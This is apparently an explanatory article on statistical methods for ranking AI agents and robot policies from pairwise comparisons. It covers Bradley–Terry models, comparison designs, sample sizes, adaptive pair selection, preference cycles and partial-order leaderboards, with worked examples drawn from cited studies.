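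The closest evidence on showing several systems together comes from *K-Sort Arena* (2024), a platform where people compare four generative models at once. In a simulation with 50 models, it needed 716 comparisons to reach a stable ranking, while a conventional system that compares two at a time needed 11,692. These counts exaggerate the benefit because each comparison of four models covers six pairs, so *K-Sort Arena* used 4,296 pairs to the conventional system's 11,692. It also used a different statistical model and a better method for choosing which models to compare, so some of the remaining advantage probably comes from those differences.

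That simulation generated its votes from preset abilities plus random noise, so it could not show whether a common scenario helps people compare the robots. One could test this by showing the same scenarios to two groups, with two robots per clip for one group and all three for the other. The second group would see more runs of each robot, so a third group should see pairs but watch as much footage as the second.

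## Which pairs should be compared, and how many times?

It is usually best to judge every pair a few times and then use the remaining judgements to compare agents close together in the provisional ranking. The most evenly matched pair largely determines how many judgements are needed to rank all the agents. In the six-agent tournament, it would take about 1,000 games to show reliably which of the two most evenly matched agents was better, but only about 11 for the top two.

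### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which most systems use to combine votes, gives each agent *i* a positive strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

An agent of strength 2 should therefore beat an agent of strength 1 two times in three. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so one agent's strength can be set to 1.

In this invented example, people have compared three agents 30 times per pair.

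| Pair | Votes | Observed share for the first agent | Share after fitting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20–10 | 67% | 59% |
| B and C | 20–10 | 67% | 59% |
| A and C | 18–12 | 60% | 68% |

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. At those strengths, each agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 38 of its 60 comparisons, so

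30 θ_A/(θ_A + θ_B) + 30 θ_A/(θ_A + θ_C) = 38.

B's expected wins must likewise equal 30, and C's must equal 22. If C's strength is set to 1, A's is about 2.08 and B's is about 1.44, so the ranking is A, B, C. A computer can find these values by starting with equal strengths and adjusting them until the expected and actual wins agree.

The fitted shares differ from all three observed shares. A's results against B, and B's against C, suggest that A should beat C easily, but A won only 18 of the 30 votes between A and C. The model has only one strength per agent, so it cannot match all three observed shares exactly.

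Unlike one person's mental ranking, the model pools votes from people who each saw only one pair. It also gives more weight to a result of 20–10 than to one of 2–1, although the winning share is the same, and it shows how uncertain the ranking is. In the example, the 95% interval for A's chance of beating B runs from 44% to 72%, so 90 votes are not enough to tell which is better. For A against C, the interval runs from 53% to 79%, which is decent evidence that A is better.

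However, a vote records only which agent won, not how convincingly, and the basic model gives careful and careless judges equal weight. The intervals above also assume that all 90 votes are independent. If three people cast 30 votes each, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Jangir and colleagues calculated their intervals with a "sandwich" estimator, which uses the mismatches between the votes and the model's predictions, so the intervals remain reasonable if the model is only roughly right. The formula still treats every vote as independent, although one crowdworker could cast many.

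When there are few comparisons, an agent may win all of them. Its best-fitting strength is then infinite, because a higher strength always makes the results more probable. Atreya and colleagues mention the usual remedy, a penalty on extreme strengths.

Many leaderboards convert the strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Two agents with equal ratings have even odds of winning a comparison, and a 400-point gap gives the higher-rated agent odds of ten to one. In the example, A is 64 points above B.

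### Chains, reference agents and all pairs

With a fixed number of judgements, one can compare a few pairs many times or many pairs a few times. A chain compares A with B, B with C, and so on. Another design compares every other agent with a single reference agent. With three agents, this is the same as a chain with the reference in the middle, so the table uses six. It assumes that the agents are nearly equal in strength and that 600 judgements are divided equally among the chosen pairs.

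| | Chain | One reference agent | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Judgements per pair | 120 | 120 | 40 |
| Standard error of the gap between two agents compared directly, in rating points | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Largest standard error for any two agents | 71 | 45 | 32 |
| Spare comparisons that can reveal an inconsistency | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In a chain, the estimated gap between the first and last agents is the sum of five estimates. Their errors are independent, so the variances add and the standard error grows by a factor of √5, from 32 to 71 points. With a reference agent, any two agents are at most two steps apart, so the standard error grows by a factor of at most √2.

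Comparing all pairs leaves just 40 direct judgements for each pair, but A's and B's results against C and each of the other three agents also help to estimate the gap between A and B. Together, these indirect comparisons make up exactly for the 80 missing direct judgements.

A chain therefore estimates the gaps between neighbours as precisely as all pairs would, but only if its agents are already in the true order, which is usually what people are trying to find out. Suppose there are three agents, and judges compare each chosen pair once and are right 95% of the time. If the agent in the middle of the chain is really the second best, the two judgements give the whole order correctly 90% of the time. If it is the best or worst, correct judgements show only that it is first or last, and the order of the other two is a guess. A chain in random order gives the right ranking about 60% of the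 time, compared with 87% for all three pairs. Even with perfect judges, a random chain would give the right ranking only two thirds of the time.

Repeated votes can improve on this, because the margins then provide information. If A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model ranks A above B even though they were never compared. This ranking is only as reliable as the model, and a chain provides no way to check it. In the example with 90 votes, the first two results alone would imply that A beats C 80% of the time, but A won only 60% of the direct comparisons. This discrepancy could be chance, since one at least as large would occur about one time in seven, but a chain would have omitted the comparison that revealed it.

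A wrong judgement in a chain is equally hard to notice. If judges wrongly prefer B to A and then rightly prefer B to C, the two results don't contradict each other. Comparing A with C as well would not always expose the mistake, but some mistakes would then produce a cycle. The results can't form a cycle in a chain or when every agent is compared only with a single reference agent.

In the tournament that Dodge and colleagues ran, the results between neighbours in the ranking imply, under the Bradley–Terry model, that the best agent should beat the third in 84% of games, the fourth in 86% and the fifth in 90%. The best agent did win 837 of 1,000 games against the third, but it won 1,932 of 2,000, or 97%, against the fourth and fifth. That difference is too large to be due to chance over so many games. A chain would have given the right order but understated how much better the best agent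 was, perhaps because no single score fully describes how these agents play each other.

A reference agent is convenient when new agents keep arriving, because each new agent needs to be compared with only one other. The reference should be of middling strength, because a comparison gives the most information when the two agents are evenly matched. The information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that one of them wins. If the reference wins or loses 90% of its comparisons with another agent, each gives only 36% as much information as an even match, so the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons. All-pairs designs have a similar weakness, because they compare the best agent with the worst as often as they compare two nearly equal agents.

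### How many judgements does a close pair need?

If the better agent wins each game with probability *p*, its share of *n* games has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, *p* has to be about 1.645 standard errors above one half. This gives

*n* ≈ 1.645² *p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − ½)².

| Adjacent agents in the tournament | Wins for the better agent, out of 1,000 | Games needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time |
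|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 726 | about 11 |
| 2 and 3 | 668 | about 21 |
| 3 and 4 | 526 | about 1,000 |
| 4 and 5 | 592 | about 77 |
| 5 and 6 | 909 | 3 |

(The last figure is an exact calculation, because the formula is inaccurate for so few games.)

The third and fourth agents account for about 90% of the games in the table. When two agents are close, *p*(1 − *p*) is nearly ¼, so the number of games needed depends almost entirely on the gap between *p* and one half. Halving the gap quadruples the number of games needed, and cutting it to a tenth multiplies the number by a hundred.

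If each adjacent pair is ordered correctly 95% of the time, the full ranking of six agents is correct only 77% of the time. Raising this to 95% requires about 99% accuracy on each pair, which roughly doubles the number of games needed for the closest pair, to 2,000.

Human evaluation may require even more judgements, because these figures assume that judges always identify the winner correctly. If judges name the wrong winner 10% of the time, the better agent gets 52.1% of the votes instead of 52.6%, and the closest pair needs about 1,560 judgements for 95% accuracy. Each judgement should also come from a new game or clip, so that one unlucky clip cannot decide the result.

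A simple theorem gives the number of comparisons that is enough to recover a full ranking of *n* agents. Suppose the better agent in every pair wins with probability at least ½ + Δ, and all results are independent. If every pair is compared at least

*m* = ln(*n*(*n* − 1)/(2δ)) / (2Δ²)

times, the majorities give the complete true order with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof has two steps:

1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent observations, implies that the majority for one pair is wrong with probability at most e^(−2*m*Δ²).
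2. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any majority is wrong is at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 times this. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

The number of agents appears only inside the logarithm, so it matters much less than the smallest gap. For the six tournament agents, with Δ = 0.026 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 4,200 comparisons per pair, or 63,000 in all. This guarantee is cautious, and fewer would probably be enough. Even by this formula, only the closest pair needs that many. The next-closest, at 592 to 408, needs 337. Comparing the closest pair 4,200 times and each of the other 14 pairs 337 times would provide the same guarantee with about 8,900 comparisons.

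It may not be worth separating the closest pair. A buyer who picks the fourth agent over the third gives up very little if the third wins 52.6% of the games between them. Evaluators can decide beforehand on the smallest difference that matters. If that is a win rate of 55%, about 270 games per pair are enough, and agents that still can't be separated can share a range of ranks.

### Choosing pairs as the votes come in

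The saving from 63,000 comparisons to 8,900 depends on knowing in advance which pair is close. Adaptive methods try to learn this during the evaluation. *RoboColosseum* cites work on active ranking by Heckel and colleagues (2018) as a precedent for prioritising uncertain pairs in costly robot trials.

Shen, Kovačič and colleagues (2026), in *4DCodeBench*, used an adaptive rule to rank AI models that write code to reconstruct a video as a moving 3D scene. In each trial, a person watched the original video and two reconstructions, and chose the closer one or declared a tie. The study covered 17 models and collected 3,587 judgements from 76 people, an average of 26 for each of the 136 pairs. After picking the scene with the fewest judgements so far, the software drew models *a* and *b* with a probability proportional to

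√(*v*/*n*) − √(*v*/(*n* + 1)),

where *n* is the number of past judgements on the pair and *v* is the variance of their outcomes. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's average result, and the second is roughly what it would be after one more judgement. The rule therefore favours pairs where another vote should reduce the uncertainty most.

| Past votes on the pair | Relative chance of being drawn |
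|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 1 |
| 10 to 10 | 2.3 |
| 5 votes, with the same variance as 10 to 10 | about 17 |

As the table shows, the rule depends much more on how many votes a pair has than on how close it is. After repeated draws under this formula, a pair that splits evenly would have only about 1.4 times as many votes as one that splits 95 to 5. The rule also barely distinguishes a 50–50 pair from a 60–40 pair, since their variances are 0.25 and 0.24, even though 100 votes would settle the order of the 60–40 pair but not of the 50–50 pair. Targeting pairs whose intervals still include an even split would make more sense for recovering an order.

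The rule can also fail when a pair has very few votes. After a 3–0 result, the observed variance is zero, so the formula taken literally would never draw that pair again. But two equal agents produce a 3–0 result one way or the other a quarter of the time. An adaptive system therefore needs a minimum number of votes per pair, or some other protection against early flukes.

Adaptive sampling also over-represents some pairs in the votes. Shen and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing its pair. The weights would be unnecessary if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, but when it is only approximately right, they keep the most frequently drawn pairs from dominating the estimated strengths.

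The resulting order closely matched one from an AI judge that also compared pairs of reconstructions, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be an identical order). But on individual comparisons, the AI judge agreed with people about as often as chance when the two models were within 50 rating points. Agreement reached 75% at a gap of 132 points and 90% at 343. The overall ranking can therefore be nearly the same even if single judgements on the closest pairs are nearly uninformative. These results don't show how much the adaptive rule helped, because Shen and colleagues used it to run their study and didn't compare it with choosing pairs at random.

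Lanctot and colleagues compared ways of choosing agents, although most of the methods they tested pick agents at random. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method chose a task and two agents, received their scores and updated its ranking. They averaged the ranking error over all rounds, so a method had to find a good order early to do well. One set of tests used eight artificial agents and 50 tasks. Another simulated the scores of eight players on 57 Atari games, using published means and standard deviations.

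The clearest adaptive method was BasicUCB. It adds a bonus to the average score so far of agents it has seldom tried, tends to pick agents with high totals, and ranks agents by how often it picked them. The table compares it with two methods that choose agents at random, one averaging their scores and the other fitting Elo ratings to their wins and losses.

| Average error over all rounds | BasicUCB | Random choice, average scores | Random choice, Elo |
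|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial agents, whole order | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Artificial agents, top three | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Atari, whole order | 0.074 | 0.260 | 0.011 |
| Atari, top three | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.033 |

(The artificial results are for tasks that mostly agree on the order of the agents.)

With the artificial agents, BasicUCB found the top three efficiently, but it was slower to find the whole order than choosing agents at random and averaging their scores. It spends most of its rounds on agents that look strong, so it learns little about the rest. On Atari it was among the worst methods. Adaptive choice is probably not the main reason, since averaging the scores of randomly chosen agents did just as badly on the top three and worse on the whole order. Both methods pool scores from very different games, so one game with large score differences can outweigh several with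 small ones. The reference order also favours methods that use only wins and losses, because it was built from the agents' rankings within each game.

Three other methods in the Atari test chose agents unevenly and also did worse than Elo with random pairs. But none of the four was designed to pick the pairs whose order was most in doubt. Lanctot and colleagues leave sampling based on uncertainty to future work. For now, the main argument for concentrating on close pairs is the arithmetic, and random pairs are a reasonable default.

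### How well do pooled votes rank robots?

In Atreya and colleagues' trials with physical robots, a central server drew each pair at random from seven policies, rather than adaptively, and hid their identities from the evaluator. The evaluator chose a task, arranged the scene, ran both policies in turn from nearly the same starting conditions, then voted and explained the choice. Scenes could differ between comparisons, so laboratories did not have to reproduce each other's tables and lighting.

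This freedom conflicts with the basic Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. Two policies may both succeed at an easy task and both fail at a hard one, which says little about their relative strength. Atreya and colleagues therefore added hidden task types, each with its own difficulty, and let every policy be better or worse than usual at each type. In the simplest version, A beats B when A solves the task and B does not. The chance of this is

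Σₜ νₜ *q*_A,ₜ (1 − *q*_B,ₜ),

where νₜ is the share of tasks of type *t* and *q* is a policy's chance of solving a task of that type. The model infers the types from the votes alone.

The reference order was based on average progress scores. Rankings from the votes correlated better with it than rankings from a conventional evaluation, which tested every policy 44 times on 17 fixed tasks. The model with task types came closest to the reference, ahead of Elo and the basic Bradley–Terry model. However, the votes had an advantage because the reference scores came from the same tasks as the votes, while the conventional evaluation used others. The best model also has more than 500 parameters for 612 votes at its default setting of 60 task types, so the result depends heavily on the penalties that keep those parameters small.

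About 100 comparisons, or roughly five per pair, were enough for a good approximate ranking, but not necessarily for the exact order, since one close pair can need 1,000 games. A correlation can be high even when neighbouring policies are in the wrong order. The study's other measure, mean maximum rank violation, takes account of how much the policies' performance differs, so it also penalises a swap of two nearly equal policies only lightly.

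Ranking by progress scores instead of votes also gave a result close to the reference, as expected, since the reference consists of progress scores. The scores and the preference disagreed in 11% of comparisons. For example, two policies could both finish a task while one moved more decisively. Votes can capture this difference, but it counts as error when the reference is based on progress.

Jangir and colleagues collected far more votes per pair, with 8,749 comparisons of six policies in 70 simulated scenes, or an average of 583 for each of the 15 pairs. If the votes were independent, evenly spread across the pairs and all decisive, this would be enough to order a pair correctly at least 95% of the time when at least 53.4% of viewers prefer the better policy. Each comparison showed two policies attempting the same task from the same starting position, and the viewers did not know which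 policies they were watching.

The human ranking exactly matched the order from an AI judge's progress scores. Two unrelated orders of six policies would match only one time in 720, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But the AI judge's scores came from the same kind of simulation, so both rankings could be wrong about real robots in the same way. The study compared simulation with reality on only one task and three policies, two of which succeeded and one of which failed in both settings. This supports the simulation on that task, but it doesn't show whether the order of all six policies would hold on real robots.

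### Are groups better than pairs?

People could also compare several behaviours at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten people who had at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The aim was to train a simulated one-legged robot, not to rank finished agents. All the clips showed the robot while it was still learning, and the participants' preferences shaped what it learned next.

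Each expert spent 21 minutes with each of two interfaces. One showed two clips at a time. The other showed a map of all the clips, with similar behaviours close together, and let the expert compare one group of clips with another. One advantage of comparing groups is that a single decision produces several preferences between individual clips.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences given in the same time | baseline | 86.7% more |
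| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Rated easier to use | yes | no |

The experts found the group interface more efficient and useful, but they found pairs easier. One said groups allowed more comparisons at once but were "more cognitively demanding". The difference in reward was not statistically significant with only ten people.

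The increase in preferences also overstates the gain in information, because preferences from one decision are not independent. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave each method the same number of preferences in a simulation, groups chosen by an algorithm produced worse robots than pairs did. Groups that the simulated user found by exploring the clips did slightly better than pairs, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.08). So the benefit seems to come from collecting more preferences in the same time, and perhaps from letting people choose what to compare.

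Comparing groups would be less useful for ranking finished agents. One correct judgement that agents 1, 2 and 3 are better than agents 4, 5 and 6 settles nine of the 15 pairs, but only one of the five pairs that are adjacent in the ranking, and it gives no information about the order within either group. Asking people to rank the members of a group, as K-Sort Arena does with four models at a time, would also cover the pairs within that group, though the judge would again have to keep several agents in mind.

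## When is there no single true order to recover?

There is no single true order when reasonable measures of performance disagree, when agents beat each other in a cycle, when judges want different things, or when the agents are too close to separate. In each case, a ranking can be marked wrong even though the judges made no mistake. More judgements can sometimes separate close agents, but they don't resolve the other three cases.

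### When measures disagree

In the tournament that Dodge and colleagues ran, the order of the third, fourth and fifth agents depends on which opponents they play, even though every agent beat all the agents ranked below it.

| Agent | Tournament wins, out of 5,000 | Wins against a random player | Wins against the sixth agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 2,712 | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fourth | 2,017 | 73.0% | 85.8% |
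| Fifth | 1,474 | 81.4% | 90.9% |

Each column gives a different order, and the last one reverses the tournament's order. Each percentage comes from 1,000 games, so the reversals are unlikely to be due to chance. The fourth agent beat the fifth head to head but did worse than the fifth against both weak opponents. So the participants who ranked the fifth agent above the fourth were wrong only because the researchers took the tournament as the true order.

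Even the tournament totals depend on which agents take part. If 11 more copies of the sixth agent (voting theorists call these clones) had played, with the same results, the fifth agent would have had 11,473 wins, the fourth 11,455 and the third 11,270. That reverses the order of the three. The third agent would still beat the fourth and fifth head to head, so a method that uses only the winner of each pair would keep the original order.

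*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows that clones can distort Elo ratings too. In its example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the ratings imply that A beats C only 63% of the time.

The same paper compares eight agents on 54 Atari games and finds that no two games produce the same ranking. The 54 rankings could easily all differ and still be similar, because eight agents have 40,320 possible orders. The researchers combined the rankings using nine voting rules, and Rainbow came first under all of them. Only A3C moved relative to the others when the rule changed. So measures can produce different complete orders and still put the same agent first and most of the others in the same order.

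Evaluators should therefore choose the measure before they see the results and match it to how people will use the agent. Someone who wants a practice opponent for beginners may learn more from the games against a random player than from the tournament.

### When agents beat each other in a cycle

Some cycles come from judges' errors and tend to disappear as votes accumulate. Others are real. Suppose three game-playing agents have these win rates over an unlimited number of games:

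| Pair | True win rate of the first agent | Win rate in the fitted Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 62% |
| B against C | 70% | 52% |
| A against C | 45% | 63% |

Suppose agent A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Then no set of single scores can always give the likely winner the higher score, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's.

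In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds around any such loop must multiply to 1:

(θ_A/θ_B) × (θ_B/θ_C) × (θ_C/θ_A) = 1.

Here the true odds are 4, 2.33 and 1.22, and their product is about 11.4. The model still produces an order. If every pair plays equally often, it ranks the agents by total wins, which puts A first, B second and C third. It also rates C as an easier opponent for A than B is, although C is the only agent that beats A. More games would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

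*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* recommends a voting method called maximal lotteries, which gives each agent a probability instead of a place. The probabilities are set so that no rival, or mixture of rivals, would on average win more votes than it lost against an agent drawn from the lottery. In the example, A gets 36%, B gets 9% and C, which the Bradley–Terry model puts last, gets 55%. An iterative version puts all three on one level of the ranking, which shows that they have no simple order. It then removes them and repeats the calculation for the remaining agents.

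*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) documents a real cycle among three programs that play Go. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using only a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other using only a policy network, which suggests moves. The third was Zen, an earlier commercial program. The value version beat the policy version, the policy version beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version.

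The strongest version of AlphaGo still beat all the others, so the cycle would have mattered only to someone choosing among the rest. *α-Rank* (2019) also finds a clear winner among seven versions of AlphaGo. Its method simulates a population that keeps switching to agents that do well against the current one, and in the long run the whole population ends up using the strongest version. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) likewise finds that the relationships between AlphaGo agents are strongly transitive, meaning they mostly fit one order.

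Zen was not among those seven, so this cycle appeared only when a program from another developer joined the comparison. One example can't show that rival products are generally more prone to cycles than versions of one product, but it suggests that an order among versions of one agent may not extend to its competitors.

According to *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), cycles often arise in games where players move simultaneously or cannot see everything, such as poker and StarCraft. In these games, an agent that beats its previous version may still lose to an older one. Developers who test each new version only against the last could therefore mistake a cycle for steady progress.

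This kind of cycle cannot occur when the true order comes from one number per agent, such as the mean reward of each of the three robots in the experiment by Du and colleagues. Comparing the same robots scenario by scenario can still produce a cycle, because the first robot may do better than the second in most scenarios, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first.

### When judges want different things

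A group of judges can also produce a cycle even when each judge is consistent. In this invented example, three buyers rank a cautious car, a fast car and a smooth car.

| What the buyer wants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, then speed | Cautious | Fast | Smooth |
| Speed, then comfort | Fast | Smooth | Cautious |
| Comfort, then safety | Smooth | Cautious | Fast |

Two of the three buyers prefer the cautious car to the fast one, two prefer the fast car to the smooth one, and two prefer the smooth car to the cautious one. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although no single buyer's preferences do. Surveying 3,000 people would give the same result if the three types of buyer were equally common.

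Majority cycles are more or less common depending on how much people disagree. If three people each ranked three agents by choosing one of the six possible orders at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Cycles should be rarer among people who broadly want the same thing.

Voting theory can show how each method of combining votes will behave, but not which option is really best. One common requirement is that a method should put the Condorcet winner first, if there is one. This is the option that beats every other option by majority vote. Another requirement is that if two separate groups choose the same winner, combining their votes should not change it. Lanctot and colleagues explain in a 2023 paper that no method can always meet both requirements unless it can answer with probabilities, as maximal lotteries do. Evaluators who want a definite winner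 have to decide which requirement matters more.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, look for the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences in the votes. An older method, Kemeny–Young, finds it by checking every order, but ten agents already have 3.6 million. Soft Condorcet Optimization gives each agent *a* a rating θ_a and adjusts the ratings to minimise

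Σ *N*(*a*, *b*) / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ)),

where *N*(*a*, *b*) is the number of votes that place *a* above *b*, and τ controls how gradually the penalty changes. If *a*'s rating is far above *b*'s, these votes add almost nothing to the sum. If it is far below, each vote adds almost 1. The sum is therefore a smooth version of the number of contradicted preferences, and a computer can reduce it step by step.

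The paper illustrates the difference from Elo with five voters. Two rank the agents A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and B by three votes to two. But A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C only six, so Elo puts A first. The order C, A, B contradicts four of the voters' pairwise preferences, while Elo's order, A, C, B, contradicts five.

One could defend Elo's answer, though Lanctot and colleagues treat it as a failure. Two of the five voters put C last, and nobody puts A below second place. If the five people had to share one agent, A might be the better compromise. The two methods serve different aims, and an evaluator can't use the votes alone to decide which aim to adopt.

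If a Condorcet winner exists, minimizing the sum provably gives it the highest allowed rating. In practice, the step-by-step search can stop before it reaches that minimum. On collections of real votes with up to 500 options, the search put the Condorcet winner first at least 92% of the time, but on larger collections it did so only 56% of the time.

They also tested the method on Diplomacy, a strategy game for seven players. After learning from about 28,000 games, it misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each new game, compared with 8.34 for Elo and 10.5 for guessing. The improvement over Elo is small and probably slightly overstated, because 8.10 was the lowest error on the test games before further training raised it.

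Minimising contradictions doesn't remove a real cycle. For the three car buyers, three of the six possible orders each contradict four preferences, and the other three each contradict five. The three best orders are tied, so any single order the method reported would be partly arbitrary.

A ranking can also fail a large group of users even when there is no cycle. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, describes two populations choosing among six language models. In one, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The other population has ten equal groups with more varied preferences. In both populations, every pair of models splits 60% to 40% in the same direction, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f.

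Suppose users try only the top three models. Everyone in the varied population has their favourite among them, but 40% of people in the divided population see only the three models they like least. With one vote from each person, nobody could tell the two populations apart, however many people voted, because seeing which preferences go together requires several votes from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore want a leaderboard to be locally stable. A top *k* is locally stable if, for every excluded model, at most 1/*k* of users prefer it to all *k* included ones. The divided population's top three fails because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which is more than the limit of one third. Putting f in the top three would fix this. Similarly, a top three made up only of cautious cars would break the rule if 40% of buyers preferred a particular fast car to all three.

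The algorithms are designed to meet this condition at every list length, but the proven guarantee is much weaker. For a chosen set of *k* models, it limits the dissatisfied share to about 16/*k*. For a full ranking, the best proven limit is about 64/*k*. Since no share can exceed 100%, the guarantee for rankings places no real limit on dissatisfaction with a top three, or even a top 60.

The algorithms did much better in simulations than the guarantee requires. In a simulation of 20 language models, based on votes from the public leaderboard LMArena, both ranking algorithms met the original 1/*k* limit at every length. The Bradley–Terry ranking broke it for the top four and top five when users within each group had very similar preferences, but not when their preferences varied widely. The researchers created the groups from prompt categories, so the simulation doesn't show how divided real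 users are. The algorithms also need to choose several comparisons for each user as votes come in, so they can't correct a leaderboard from old votes alone.

When people want agents for clearly different purposes, separate rankings may be easier to understand than a combined one. A buyer can use one list for safety and another for speed without having to know how a voting method balanced the two.

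### When agents are too close or the target is unclear

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) examines whether published scores justify the order of the agents. In one example, two coding agents scored 0.792 and 0.788 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. They solved 396 and 394 problems, respectively.

Some repositories supply many more problems than others. When Huang gave every repository equal weight, the order reversed, and the first agent scored 0.768 to the second's 0.780. But the 95% intervals overlap almost entirely (0.690 to 0.833 and 0.694 to 0.846), so the reversal is no evidence that the second agent is better either. The published order depends on two problems and on a choice of weights that a user may not share.

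Under Huang's rule, one agent counts as better than another only if the interval for the difference excludes zero and the estimated difference is at least two percentage points. The two-point margin is a default, and Huang says that users who know how large an improvement would justify switching agents should use their own threshold instead.

The ten agents with the highest raw scores form 45 pairs. With equal weight for each repository, the rule found a stable winner in five of them. In a sixth pair, the result depended too much on the choice of weights, and in the remaining 39 the evidence was too weak or the difference too small. An analysis that corrected for testing all 45 pairs at once could not separate the agents in any pair.

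Huang uses the label "underpowered" for both weak evidence and a small difference, but a buyer should treat them differently. The following invented intervals show why.

| 95% interval for A's score minus B's, in points | Best report with a two-point margin |
|---|---|
| 3 to 9 | A is better |
| −1 to 1 | A practical tie |
| 0.3 to 1.5 | A is slightly better, but a practical tie |
| −5 to 9 | Unresolved |

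A tie means the evidence shows that any difference between two agents is too small to matter. Agents in an unresolved pair may still differ a lot, so more testing could be worthwhile. Calling unresolved pairs ties as well would make the agents in the last row look interchangeable.

Agents with tied scores can't always be placed in a single ranked list. Suppose three agents have precisely measured scores of 80, 78.5 and 77, and scores within two points count as tied. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first is better than the third. Giving all three the same rank would hide the difference between the first and third. A partial order, which orders some pairs and leaves others open, can report that difference correctly.

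A partial order is also appropriate when nobody knows which tasks users will give the agents. Suppose A leads B by 6 points on the kind of task that makes up 70% of a test, and trails by 8 points on the other 30%. A leads by 1.8 points overall, but B would lead if the share of the first kind fell below 57%. Huang calculates how far the task weights must move to reverse each result, so readers can judge whether such a change is plausible. If the evaluator can't narrow down the mix of tasks, the report should order only the pairs whose order is the same under every plausible mix.

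The order can depend as much on who judges whether an agent succeeded as on which tasks are used. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded runs by web agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when human experts label the runs, but GPT-4o ranks first when a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, labels them. An evaluator who wants to know what experts would accept should report the experts' order, or at least not present the model's labels as equivalent.

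Some leaderboards are less uncertain than this. On the same collection, four of the six pairs had a stable winner when the three benchmarks that all four agents had attempted were weighted equally. Calling these four pairs ties would be as misleading as inventing a winner for the close pairs.

### When the buyer still has to choose

A drawback of partial orders is that they don't always identify a single best option. Blair, the car buyer from the beginning, has to choose a car even if the evidence doesn't show which of two is better. Without other information, it is reasonable to choose the one with the higher score, since that is usually at least as good a bet as tossing a coin.

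Forcing the agents into a single order does little harm when they differ little, if at all, on the measure the buyer cares about, they cost about the same, and switching later is easy.

When agents tie on performance, a buyer can choose between them on other grounds, such as price, but a forced ranking can obscure the tie. Huang compared four customer-service agents on success rates and could not establish which was better in any of the six pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, but o4-mini was the better choice for a buyer willing to give up at least about 5.1 percentage points of success to save one dollar per conversation. Someone who saw only the ranking might pay more for Claude, even though the evidence doesn't establish that it performs better.

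When the agents form a real cycle, the best choice depends on which opponents the buyer's agent will face. In the example with A, B and C, A is the better choice for someone who expects to play mostly against B, and C is better for someone who expects to play against A. Any fixed order would mislead one of them. If an opponent can see the choice and respond, even the top-ranked agent has a weakness to exploit.

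A forced order also does more harm when others use it as the truth, for example to test judges. In the six-agent tournament, the third and fourth agents were so evenly matched that chance could explain their order, and the order of the fourth and fifth depended on the opponent. Leaving these two pairs out of the scoring would raise the participants' accuracy on pairs from 86% to 90%. Most of their mistakes would still count, and still only two participants would have a perfect ranking. Researchers can ask for a complete ranking but score only the pairs whose order is well established, so that people still have to choose but don't lose credit where there is no clear answer.
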